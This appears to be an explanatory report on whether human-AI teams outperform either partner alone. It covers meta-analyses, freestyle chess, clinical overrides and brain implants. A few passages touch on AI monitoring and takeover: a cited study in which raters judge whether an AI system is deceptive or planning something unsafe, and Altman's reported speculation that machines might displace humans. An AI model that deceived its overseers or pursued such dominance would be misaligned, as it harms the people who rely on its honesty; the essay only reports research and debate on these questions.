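The 2024 paper is mainly a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments have the three arms, and together they yield 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

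On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy on average.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the human was stronger, the team outperformed both the human and the machine working alone (g = 0.46), but when the machine was stronger, the team did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). People improved on their own performance by 0.74 with a stronger machine and by 0.40 with a weaker one, but as with the hotel reviews, the larger gain wasn't enough to match the machine.

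However, synergy was not rare. The team outperformed both partners in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, though some of these results will be due to chance. The method is also slightly biased against teams. When two partners are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably been a little lucky, and the team is compared with that inflated score. This bias can't explain the teams' large deficits when the machine was clearly stronger.

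In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the result is mostly about people accepting or overruling advice. Researchers had put a lot of effort into explaining the machine's answers to people or telling them how confident it was, but neither made a detectable difference to synergy.

Most of the machines in those experiments weren't generative. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a version of the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better partner working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

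The estimate for synergy rests on much less evidence than the one for augmentation. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they supplied only 171 of the effect sizes. Those 54 may be unusual in other ways. Eight of the 54 were statistical outliers, and leaving them out weakens the estimate to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The results also varied between experiments far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

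The encouraging rise in average synergy in the 2024 analysis has not continued. It rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, although Vaccaro and colleagues called the trend only suggestive. In the generative-AI experiments, nearly all of them new to the analysis, average synergy is below zero again.

AI agents did almost all of the work for the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company repeated the checks. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in its sample. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a sanity check and want larger independent ones. They also excluded anything that had not passed peer review, so many of the models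 in the analysis are probably a generation or more behind current ones.

### The ceiling on synergy

Both meta-analyses report what teams achieved, but how much they could have achieved is a separate question. Suppose a person and a machine each answer every item, and someone then chooses between their answers. The best possible chooser picks a right answer whenever at least one of the two is right, so that chooser's score is the ceiling for any method of choosing.

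To measure what the human adds, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Nearly 40% of the items were factual questions, most of them about different cultures, and about 30% asked whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. The rest tested reasoning or dealt with values and bias. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three raters. When these answers were compared with those of Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the items divided as follows.

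| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The top row sums to the people's accuracy, H (62.5%), and the left column sums to the machine's accuracy, M (65.3%). A perfect chooser fails only when both are wrong (the bottom right cell), so it scores 78.0%. Its 12.7-point gain over the machine is the share of all items that the people get right and the machine gets wrong.

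Choosing between the human's answer and the machine's can improve on the better partner's score by at most the share of cases that only the weaker partner gets right. When the machine is the better partner, these are the cases in which people could correct it. If the two partners have equal scores, the possible gain can be large when they make different mistakes, but it is zero when they make the same ones.

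An earlier paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a lower ceiling and almost no gain. It tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to long reading passages and detecting deception. The model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The human answer was right and the model's wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing the right answer every time either had it would have scored only about 78%.

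The best real method scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. It compared how confident the machine and the people were and sent a question to the people when the machine seemed unsure. This worked poorly because the machine was often about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even the small gain may not be real. Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size would detect an effect that small only about one time in twenty.

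In the October study, rules for choosing between the human's and the machine's answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better partner, even though the two partners were closer in ability. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-machine pairings. For each one they reported whichever rule did best on the test questions, so the average overstates how well the rules work. People correctly answered many of the questions the machine got wrong, but nothing the researchers tried could reliably identify those answers.

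Giving people help from the machine made the opportunity smaller. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet alone got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. The top right cell of the table therefore shrinks from 12.7% to about 7%, and the ceiling falls with it.

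The raters were often shown the right answer. On a set of questions about lying by AI systems, when the model's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Because the researchers did not randomly assign raters to get help, part of the change may reflect differences between the groups. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the machine's two most likely answers. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the machine was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

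Augmentation can occur without synergy partly because advice from a machine mostly helps people on items the machine can already do. Those improvements raise T above H but not above M.

Combining a model with the raters still had more potential than combining it with a second model. On test items, a perfect chooser between the raters and one of the models would have scored 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model, compared with 74.9% for a perfect chooser between the two models, because the models' mistakes overlapped more. The raters were recruited from an online platform, as in the May study. Specialists might correct more of the machine's errors, or different ones.

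Averaging forecasts instead of choosing between them did not help in a recent tournament either. For the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still going on when they made their predictions. A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Neither crowds of forecasters nor human-AI combinations beat that model.

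That comparison is a hard test for the hybrids, because the researchers knew which model was best only after the projects had closed, and with 30 projects some of its lead may be luck. An investor choosing a model beforehand might have picked a worse one, and a combination might then have helped. The hybrids also seem to have been pooled forecasts, which are weak evidence of what an investor could do by questioning a model about a project. Still, several models scored above 0.60, so the result doesn't depend on one model's luck. When the human forecasts are this much weaker, mixing them in is likely to add more error than information.

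### Where pairs have done better

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers, where the human and the machine each try to do the whole job. Pairs might do better when they create something or divide the work.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, tasks that involved creating content, such as writing text or making images, had an average synergy of 0.19, compared with −0.27 for decisions. That difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it came from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in, and they recommend generative AI for creation tasks as a promising place to look for synergy.

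The 2026 update covered only generative systems, and average synergy was still negative. But when working alone, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, while AI did much better on decisions. A team has the best chance of beating both partners when the gap between them is small, so creation tasks may still be an exception to the average.

Dividing the work has better support. In the update, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than the others (p = 0.031), and more augmentation as well. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if dividing the work had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features and didn't correct for the number of tests. If a dozen unrelated features had no effect, the chance that at least one would reach 0.031 is nearly a third. The experiments that divided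 the work may also have differed in other ways, so the result is a good reason to run more trials but is not yet strong enough to use as a rule for designing teams.

The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and they show how division can succeed or fail:

- Physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the system without them.
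- A model learned to classify images and also to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it expected to do better and passed on the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the model.
- An AI system drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the machine's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved when they wrote their own.

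In the two successful experiments, the machine made the assessment or decided who would answer, and people supplied what it lacked. In the third, editors had to start from a draft worse than what they would have written. Three experiments are too few for a general lesson, but they suggest that keeping people in charge of the final answer and getting the most from them can be different goals.

The clearest case of synergy comes from coding problems designed to require both a human and an AI. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary programming problems and added obstacles for each side. They used vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to stop the AI. They added tedious components, unfamiliar programming tools and scoring that rewarded speed to slow down people working alone. They tested 45 expert programmers and five language models. The models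 alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with AI 31.11%.

Synergy was therefore about 12 points. Even if the programmers and the models had never solved the same task, a team that always chose the better of their finished answers would have solved at most 19.56% of tasks, the sum of their separate scores. The pairs solved more than that, so they must have reached solutions that neither partner had found alone. The ceiling in the previous section applies only to teams that pick between two answers, not to a person who works through a problem with a machine.

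The tasks are not a fair sample of programming, though. Luo and colleagues accepted a problem template only if a standard commercial model solved at most 5% of the tasks made from it and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. This selection kept M near zero, so any pair that beat the person was bound to beat the machine too. Their result proves that synergy is possible on realistic problems, but does not show how common it is. It also holds only for models that still fail these tasks, and synergy tends to disappear as machines improve, as it did in chess.

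### What short experiments leave out

When an experiment has an answer key, a person has already chosen the questions for both M and T, and the score doesn't reflect how well they were chosen. Outside the laboratory, much of the value of human work may come from choosing which problems to work on. A team of scientists who pick a fruitful problem and then let a machine solve it would show no synergy on that problem, although the machine might never have worked on it otherwise. CentaurEval comes closer to testing this skill, because its requirements were vague and the programmers had to work out what the client wanted, but the researchers had decided beforehand what would count as a solution.

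Projects that last for months are also missing, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. People may learn where a machine fails. In the hotel-review task, the accuracy of workers who got warnings rose by about 0.6 points with each review, or roughly 18 points over 30 reviews. Since their average was 69%, a straight line through the results ends at about 78%, above the machine's 73%. A longer experiment might therefore have turned the standard example of failed synergy into a success, although this extrapolates from about two dozen people. But people who rely on a machine may also lose, over time, the skill that let them correct it. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates don't establish what happens to learning, skill retention or the performance of whole organisations.

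Tasks that neither partner can do alone are mostly missing from the meta-analyses too. To enter the 2024 analysis, an experiment had to report a score for the person alone and for the machine alone, and researchers seldom run an arm they expect to fail completely. A language model can't climb onto a roof to look for cracks, and the person who can may not be able to calculate whether the roof will hold. On tasks like this, H and M are both close to zero, so any success is synergy. Nobody knows what share of real work these tasks make up, so the averages in the meta-analyses can't represent work in general.

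Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples where a few rare errors can do far more harm than all the others. A radiologist who lowers the average score slightly but catches the one tumour that the machine would have missed may be worth having. To detect this benefit, researchers would have to weight each error by the harm it does and collect enough cases for the rare errors to appear in all three arms. They would also have to count the time and wages that the human adds.

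## Judging how long the human contribution will last

People who outperform a machine by working with it this year may not outperform its successor. By one argument, though, a hybrid should never do worse than its own machine, however good the machine becomes, because the team can always ignore its human member. An ideal team would discard the human's opinion if it were worthless, matching the machine's score, and would score higher if the opinion were worth anything.

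### What a second opinion is worth

The argument is correct for an ideal team. In decision theory, the value of information is the most that using it could reduce expected loss. This value can't be negative, because the user can ignore the information. So the human's and the machine's information together are worth at least as much as the machine's alone, and the difference is the most that the human can add.

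*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which combining human and AI judgments helps a lot. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient and their mistakes are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

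But the argument assumes that whoever combines the opinions does it perfectly. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and some other common measures of loss, a person's gain from AI advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly. Likewise, a team beats its machine only if the person has information the machine lacks, and that information is worth more than the penalty. To avoid the penalty altogether, people would have to know how reliable each source is and when both are likely to be wrong at once. It therefore takes skill to judge when to ignore the human's opinion, and in most teams the human has to make that judgment about their own opinion.

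The argument also leaves out the time people take to read an answer and decide whether to accept it. That time adds to wage costs, and under a tight deadline the delay may outweigh the benefit of the human's opinion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the doctor and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, and the same shadow always misled them both. The AI's flag would then add no information to the doctor's, and the probability of disease would still be 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the AI's flag for independent confirmation would put the probability at 83.1%. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

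Amin and colleagues built a model to show what happens to a human-machine team as the machine improves. In the model, a person estimates a quantity, such as how many days a bridge repair will take, and the loss is the squared error.

1. Before looking at any evidence, everyone has the same rough idea of the answer, with precision p. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher precision means less uncertainty.
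2. The world contains a large number of equally informative clues. The human has seen some of them, and their average is an estimate with precision h.
3. The machine averages its own set of clues, which gives an estimate with precision m. A better machine uses more clues, so m rises as machines improve.
4. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the human already has.
5. The human weights the rough idea and both estimates by their precision, and doesn't notice that some clues have gone in twice.

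The expected losses are then:

- human alone: 1/(p + h)
- machine alone: 1/(p + m)
- human with machine: 1/s + 2λm/s², where s = p + h + m

The first part of the last formula is what the loss would be if the human and the machine shared no clues. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field. As long as each new machine draws its clues at random from the same accessible pool, the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar clues stay roughly constant. The researchers therefore hold λ fixed and let m rise, which produces three patterns.

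With low overlap (λ below ½), even a weak machine helps. The human with the machine does best until m passes the automation threshold, after which the machine does better alone:

m_auto = [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ

With middle overlap (λ between ½ and ½ + h/(2(p + h))), a weak machine makes the human worse, because double-counting costs more than the few new clues are worth. The machine starts to help only when m passes a lower threshold:

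m_aug = (p + h)(2λ − 1)

The pair does best when m is between m_aug and m_auto. But when overlap is above the middle range, the pair never does best, so the human should work alone until m reaches h, and the machine alone after that.

If p and h are both 1, for example, the boundary between middle and high overlap is 0.75. With an overlap of 0.45, the pair does best until m reaches 1.55. With an overlap of 0.85, the machine should replace the human as soon as it is equally precise. With an overlap of 0.67, the two thresholds are 0.68 and 1.10, and the losses are as follows (lower is better).

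| Machine's precision (m) | Human alone | Machine alone | Human with machine | Ideal user of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The human with the machine does better in each successive row. Compared with the human alone, the pair starts out slightly worse, then moves ahead by a growing margin. In the last row, this gain, or augmentation, is at its highest, but there is no longer any synergy because the machine does better without the human. Comparing the pair only with the human alone would miss that change.

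The ideal user never does worse than the machine, as the original argument implied. But in the last row, the ideal user's loss is less than 2% below the machine's, so even a person with perfect judgement might not improve the results enough to justify a salary.

### What "eventually" depends on

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving while human use of it stays "stagnant". The threshold beyond which automation wins, m_auto, rises if people learn to discount evidence that they have already counted. There is no such threshold for an ideal user who has information that the machine lacks.

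The conclusion also depends on the machine having enough to learn from. In the formulas, m can rise without limit, but in the model a machine can't use clues it has no access to, such as how a patient looked on walking into the room. With an overlap of 0.45, the machine overtakes the pair only if all the clues available to it contain at least 1.55 times as much information as the human has. If they contain less, the human keeps adding something even if people get no better at using AI.

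Nobody can yet use these thresholds to predict a date. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real fields to future work, and the human in their model makes only one kind of mistake. Real users may also misjudge the machine's accuracy, a possibility the model excludes. The model's most useful result is probably the middle pattern, because it shows that a successful partnership can be a passing stage, which starts when the machine becomes good enough to help and ends when it is so good that human help no longer improves the results.

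### Human-computer chess from 1998 to 2008

Chess went through these stages. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player used a PC running the chess program of his choice. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier.

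In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributes the result to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. It also freed both men to think about strategy, although they had little time to consult it and the games were far from perfect. The León match showed that a computer could narrow the gap between two strong players, but it could not show synergy because no computer played alone.

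The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle chess tournaments on the Playchess server between 2005 and 2008, and anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers. The favourites in the first included Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

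That needed revising four days later. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. In his view, weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse process.

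People often tell the story only up to that point. Hydra returned in the second tournament, where the winning team ran on its hardware and held off a German human-computer team in the last round, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that by June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own had finished first among 112 participants in the main event of the sixth tournament. That event was a qualifying stage for a ten-player final, so the result doesn't prove that machines had overtaken teams, but it does show that a team no longer came first at every stage.

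### Regan's comparison

Tournament results depend on pairings and luck, so Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, written in 2013, he used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle events and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. His measures included how often a player chose the move that Stockfish rated best, and average error, meaning how much lower Stockfish rated the chosen moves than the best ones available.

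If teams and computers had been equally good, each would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. The teams took 85 when ranked by how well they matched Stockfish's moves, and just under half when ranked by average error.

Regan attributes the difference to one group of computer games, the CEGT engine matches, which did very well on average error. The engines in the CEGT matches he highlights had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, so the computers may have had a time advantage. The matching score has a weakness too, because a team that consulted several engines and played the move most of them recommended would probably agree more often with any later engine, whether or not the team's moves were better. Both measures could also be right if the teams found the best move more often but made worse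 mistakes when they missed it.

Together, the results support a small synergy in freestyle chess around 2005 to 2008, smaller than one would infer from the 85 places alone.

### The doubts of 2013

The economist Tyler Cowen had praised human-computer teams in a book, but by November 2013 he suspected that their time was ending. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, a post on his blog, lists four things a person could do for a chess engine:

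- steer its search away from unpromising moves
- notice where two engines disagree and have them look deeper there
- decide when a move deserves more time
- prepare an opening trap for a particular opponent's program

Cowen thought that better engines had made all of these harder to exploit except the second, and that even there people had to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between engines and had less idea which one to believe. He was relying on an online discussion among enthusiasts, and said the claims needed systematic testing. Some participants thought people no longer added anything in a 90-minute game, but still did with a day for each move. In 2008, the best teams had still been stronger than engines at 90 minutes.

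If those players were right, the human contribution disappeared first from the fastest games and then from slower ones. It would last longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation's rules don't forbid computers.

Whether people still add anything in correspondence chess is uncertain. Jon Edwards, a recent world correspondence champion, has said that the key is planning, which computers do badly. In one game of the championship final, he spent 38 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn by one square. He believes that no computer would have found the idea, but the game was still a draw. By one account, he drew all his other games in that final except two, which he won because one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew. When nearly every game is a draw, results can't reveal small differences between players.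 There is also no score for M, because every entrant is a person with an engine. A fair test would pit the best correspondence players against an engine running for the same number of days on the same hardware, with a novice typing in its moves.

A program can now choose between engines, as human players used to. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, a strong chess program, each trained to play differently. When one version's approach fails on a position, the system tries another. The combined system plays better than AlphaZero alone, so diverse approaches still help in chess, but a person no longer has to provide them.

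### Why good advice goes unused

A chess simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) suggests that people may stop being useful while they can still find good moves. The simulation paired Maia, a program that imitates the moves of strong amateur players, with Leela, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked between them. The pair played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

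Maia and Leela scored 40% and 35% alone when they were about equally strong. The pair scored up to 50% with a powerful chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager trained only to predict which partner to trust. An "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, scored 80%. The powerful engine had enough chess skill, since it would have scored 94% choosing its own moves, but as a manager it seems to have overestimated how well the pair would follow up the moves it picked.

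Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger. Both managers' advantage shrank, and in the more unequal pairs neither did better than Leela alone. The oracle still gained considerably from Maia, the weaker player, but Maia's contribution now came from a few important moves that only an oracle that knew the future could find. No people took part, and a real player can question an engine as well as choose between moves. Still, the experiment illustrates well how the ideal-team argument can remain true while the benefit of teaming up becomes impossible to obtain in practice.

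### Whether other fields will follow chess

Chess is a poor guide partly because both players see the whole board, so a human has no private evidence. A doctor who has examined a patient, or a manager who knows why two colleagues won't work together, has clues that a machine may never receive. In the model, the partnership lasts longest in these low-overlap fields. But the person's advantage weakens if cameras, microphones or better records give the machine the same evidence. It also weakens when the person types the clue into the machine, because someone is then still needed to gather the evidence but perhaps not to weigh it.

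Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas someone who commissions a house may not know what they want until they see a drawing. A machine can't look up a preference that hasn't formed yet, so the client will still be indispensable. But the architect may not be needed if a machine becomes better than architects at finding out what clients want.

Human learning is the most important difference, because the forecast that automation wins assumes that people don't learn. The experiments that found no synergy on average gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that they typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten had conditions in which people received the right answer after each case.

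Average synergy was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, on the standardised scale where 0.2 is small. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers, with average synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This is plausible because an explanation is hard to judge if you never find out whether the answer was right. However, only 24 results had both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

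What people learn also matters. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning to defer raises T towards M, but only learning when not to defer can raise it above M. Some kinds of learning may increase the overlap. Kasparov noticed in 2010 that people who trained with engines were starting to play more like computers. This makes them better players, but they have less to add to the computer's play. What users learn about one model's weaknesses may also be out of date when the next model arrives.

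The human role can also move to another part of the task. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) cites evidence from tournaments that once engines were strong, ordinary chess ability became less useful and skill at selecting and configuring engines became more so. The paper concludes that the human contribution can shift in this way as machines improve, and that people may remain useful for setting objectives and handling exceptions. The amateurs of 2005 are an example of this shift, but a program later proved able to choose between engines too. How much longer a new role keeps people useful depends on how hard that role is to automate.

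Other features of chess do seem to generalise, including the role of speed. A trading program that reacts in a hundredth of a second can't wait for a person, who needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button. Speed matters much less in deciding whom to hire. But slow decisions don't automatically favour people, because the machine can use the extra time too, as it does in correspondence chess.

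The other is that a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the machine is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer corrects 100 and spoils 40, for a gain of 60. If a later machine is wrong in only 20, the same reviewer corrects 10 and spoils 49, for a loss of 39. With these rates, reviewing does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 9%. The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, so the actual threshold may be higher.

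Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. When the machine is more accurate than the human and the team keeps any answer the two agree on, there is synergy only if the human overrides the machine rightly more often than wrongly. They checked seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three showed synergy, and in all three the doctors' first answers were at least slightly more accurate than the AI's. The AI was more accurate in the other four.

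In one of those four studies, radiologists classified knee scans with a simulated AI. They were right 76% of the time alone, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final decisions were right 77% of the time. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts show that the doctors trusted themselves too much. In all four studies without synergy, the machine was right more often than the doctors, yet the doctors kept their original answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements. In the knee study, they did so in 87%.

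So training may help, because a stubborn reviewer can learn to give way. But chess suggests that people will improve on the machine's results only for a limited time in fields where the machine sees all the evidence, the goal is fixed and machines keep improving. There is no good reason yet to expect the same where people have evidence the machine lacks and quickly find out whether they were right.

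### Signs that the human has stopped adding value

Anyone who keeps three records for each case, the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the outcome, can watch for the change directly. Competition may remove people from a job before or after they stop being useful, so staffing levels are not a reliable sign. These are better:

- Accepting the machine's answer every time would have scored at least as well as the team did. This is the most direct sign, and it needs a fresh check with each new model.
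- Fewer than half of the overrides turn out to be right. Where some errors do far more harm than others, each override should count in proportion to what was at stake.
- People need more and more time to improve on the machine. In chess, a contribution that had once fitted into a 90-minute game came to need a day per move.
- The best practitioners no longer get the best results with the machine. This may only mean that the role has moved, since amateurs were already beating grandmasters in 2005, when teams could still beat the strongest computers.
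- A program takes over the new role as well, such as choosing which model to trust, and results don't get worse.

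## Checking whether brain implants would change the result

Nearly all participants in the experiments so far worked with their machines through a screen, a keyboard or a microphone. If that connection limits their joint performance, a better one could change the results. A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, and some prominent technologists expect it to help people keep pace with AI.

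### The claim

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. Daily Maverick quotes him predicting that, in intellect, people "soon will be far surpassed in every single way" by machines. At Neuralink's first public presentation, in 2019, he argued that even a friendly AI would leave people behind, but that an interface with high bandwidth, meaning one that carries a lot of information per second, would let them come along. Computers exchange data far faster than anyone can talk or type, so Musk sees the slow human connection as the problem to fix.

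Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made a looser claim in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He thought that humans and machines had already begun to merge, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. The merge could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He called it probably the best outcome available, since two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. Without a merge, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and would then fade away.

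Much of this has little to do with intelligence. A phone that runs its owner's day controls the owner but doesn't make the owner better at anything. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, disputed that the process had started and noted Altman's assumption that the machines would want to bring people with them. Friendship with a chatbot also needs no surgery, and experiments can test it by comparing H, M and T in the usual way, so only the electrodes add something new.

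Altman has since backed a version of them by co-founding Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI would help to fund the company, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* puts its first funding at $252 million. Merge Labs' scientists want to detect brain activity with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, and to add proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that a device that helps people to imagine and understand more is as important as human-level AI. He also expects it to take many years. The company won't yet explain how the proteins would get into the brain. The likely method is gene therapy, but according to Core Memory no current gene therapy spreads widely enough.

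### What implants do in late 2026

Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). By November the company counted more than 30. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink announced US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and its users have paralysis or conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

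Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine article with the same title as Altman's piece, describes the first operation, on Noland Arbaugh in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When the user tries or intends to move, software translates the recorded signals into commands for a computer. The implant carries information only out of the brain, not into it.

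Researchers usually measure cursor control by having the user select highlighted squares on a grid. With N squares, a correct selection counts for log₂(N − 1) bits and a wrong one cancels a correct one. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, each correct selection is worth 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second, which on such a grid would be slightly more than one square a second. The company announced the record in a 2 October post, reproduced in ETV Bharat (2026), and claimed that it exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second. ETV Bharat points out that nobody has independently checked the comparison.

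Progress has been steady but much slower than Musk forecast. In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years. So far Neuralink's record is about three times the Stanford figure. In *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, Łysoń (2026) gives Neuralink's previous record as 10.39 bits per second and warns that such figures come from different tasks.

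Implants that decode attempted speech or typing give results in words.

| Implant | Words per minute | Word errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.6% | The faster of two participants |
| Speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | One participant |
| Speech, University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | One participant |
| Speech, University of California, Davis, 2026 | 56 on average | Under 1% in controlled tests | One participant, at home |
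| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | One participant, in the first week |

The typing result comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports that some users type up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each standing for a letter.

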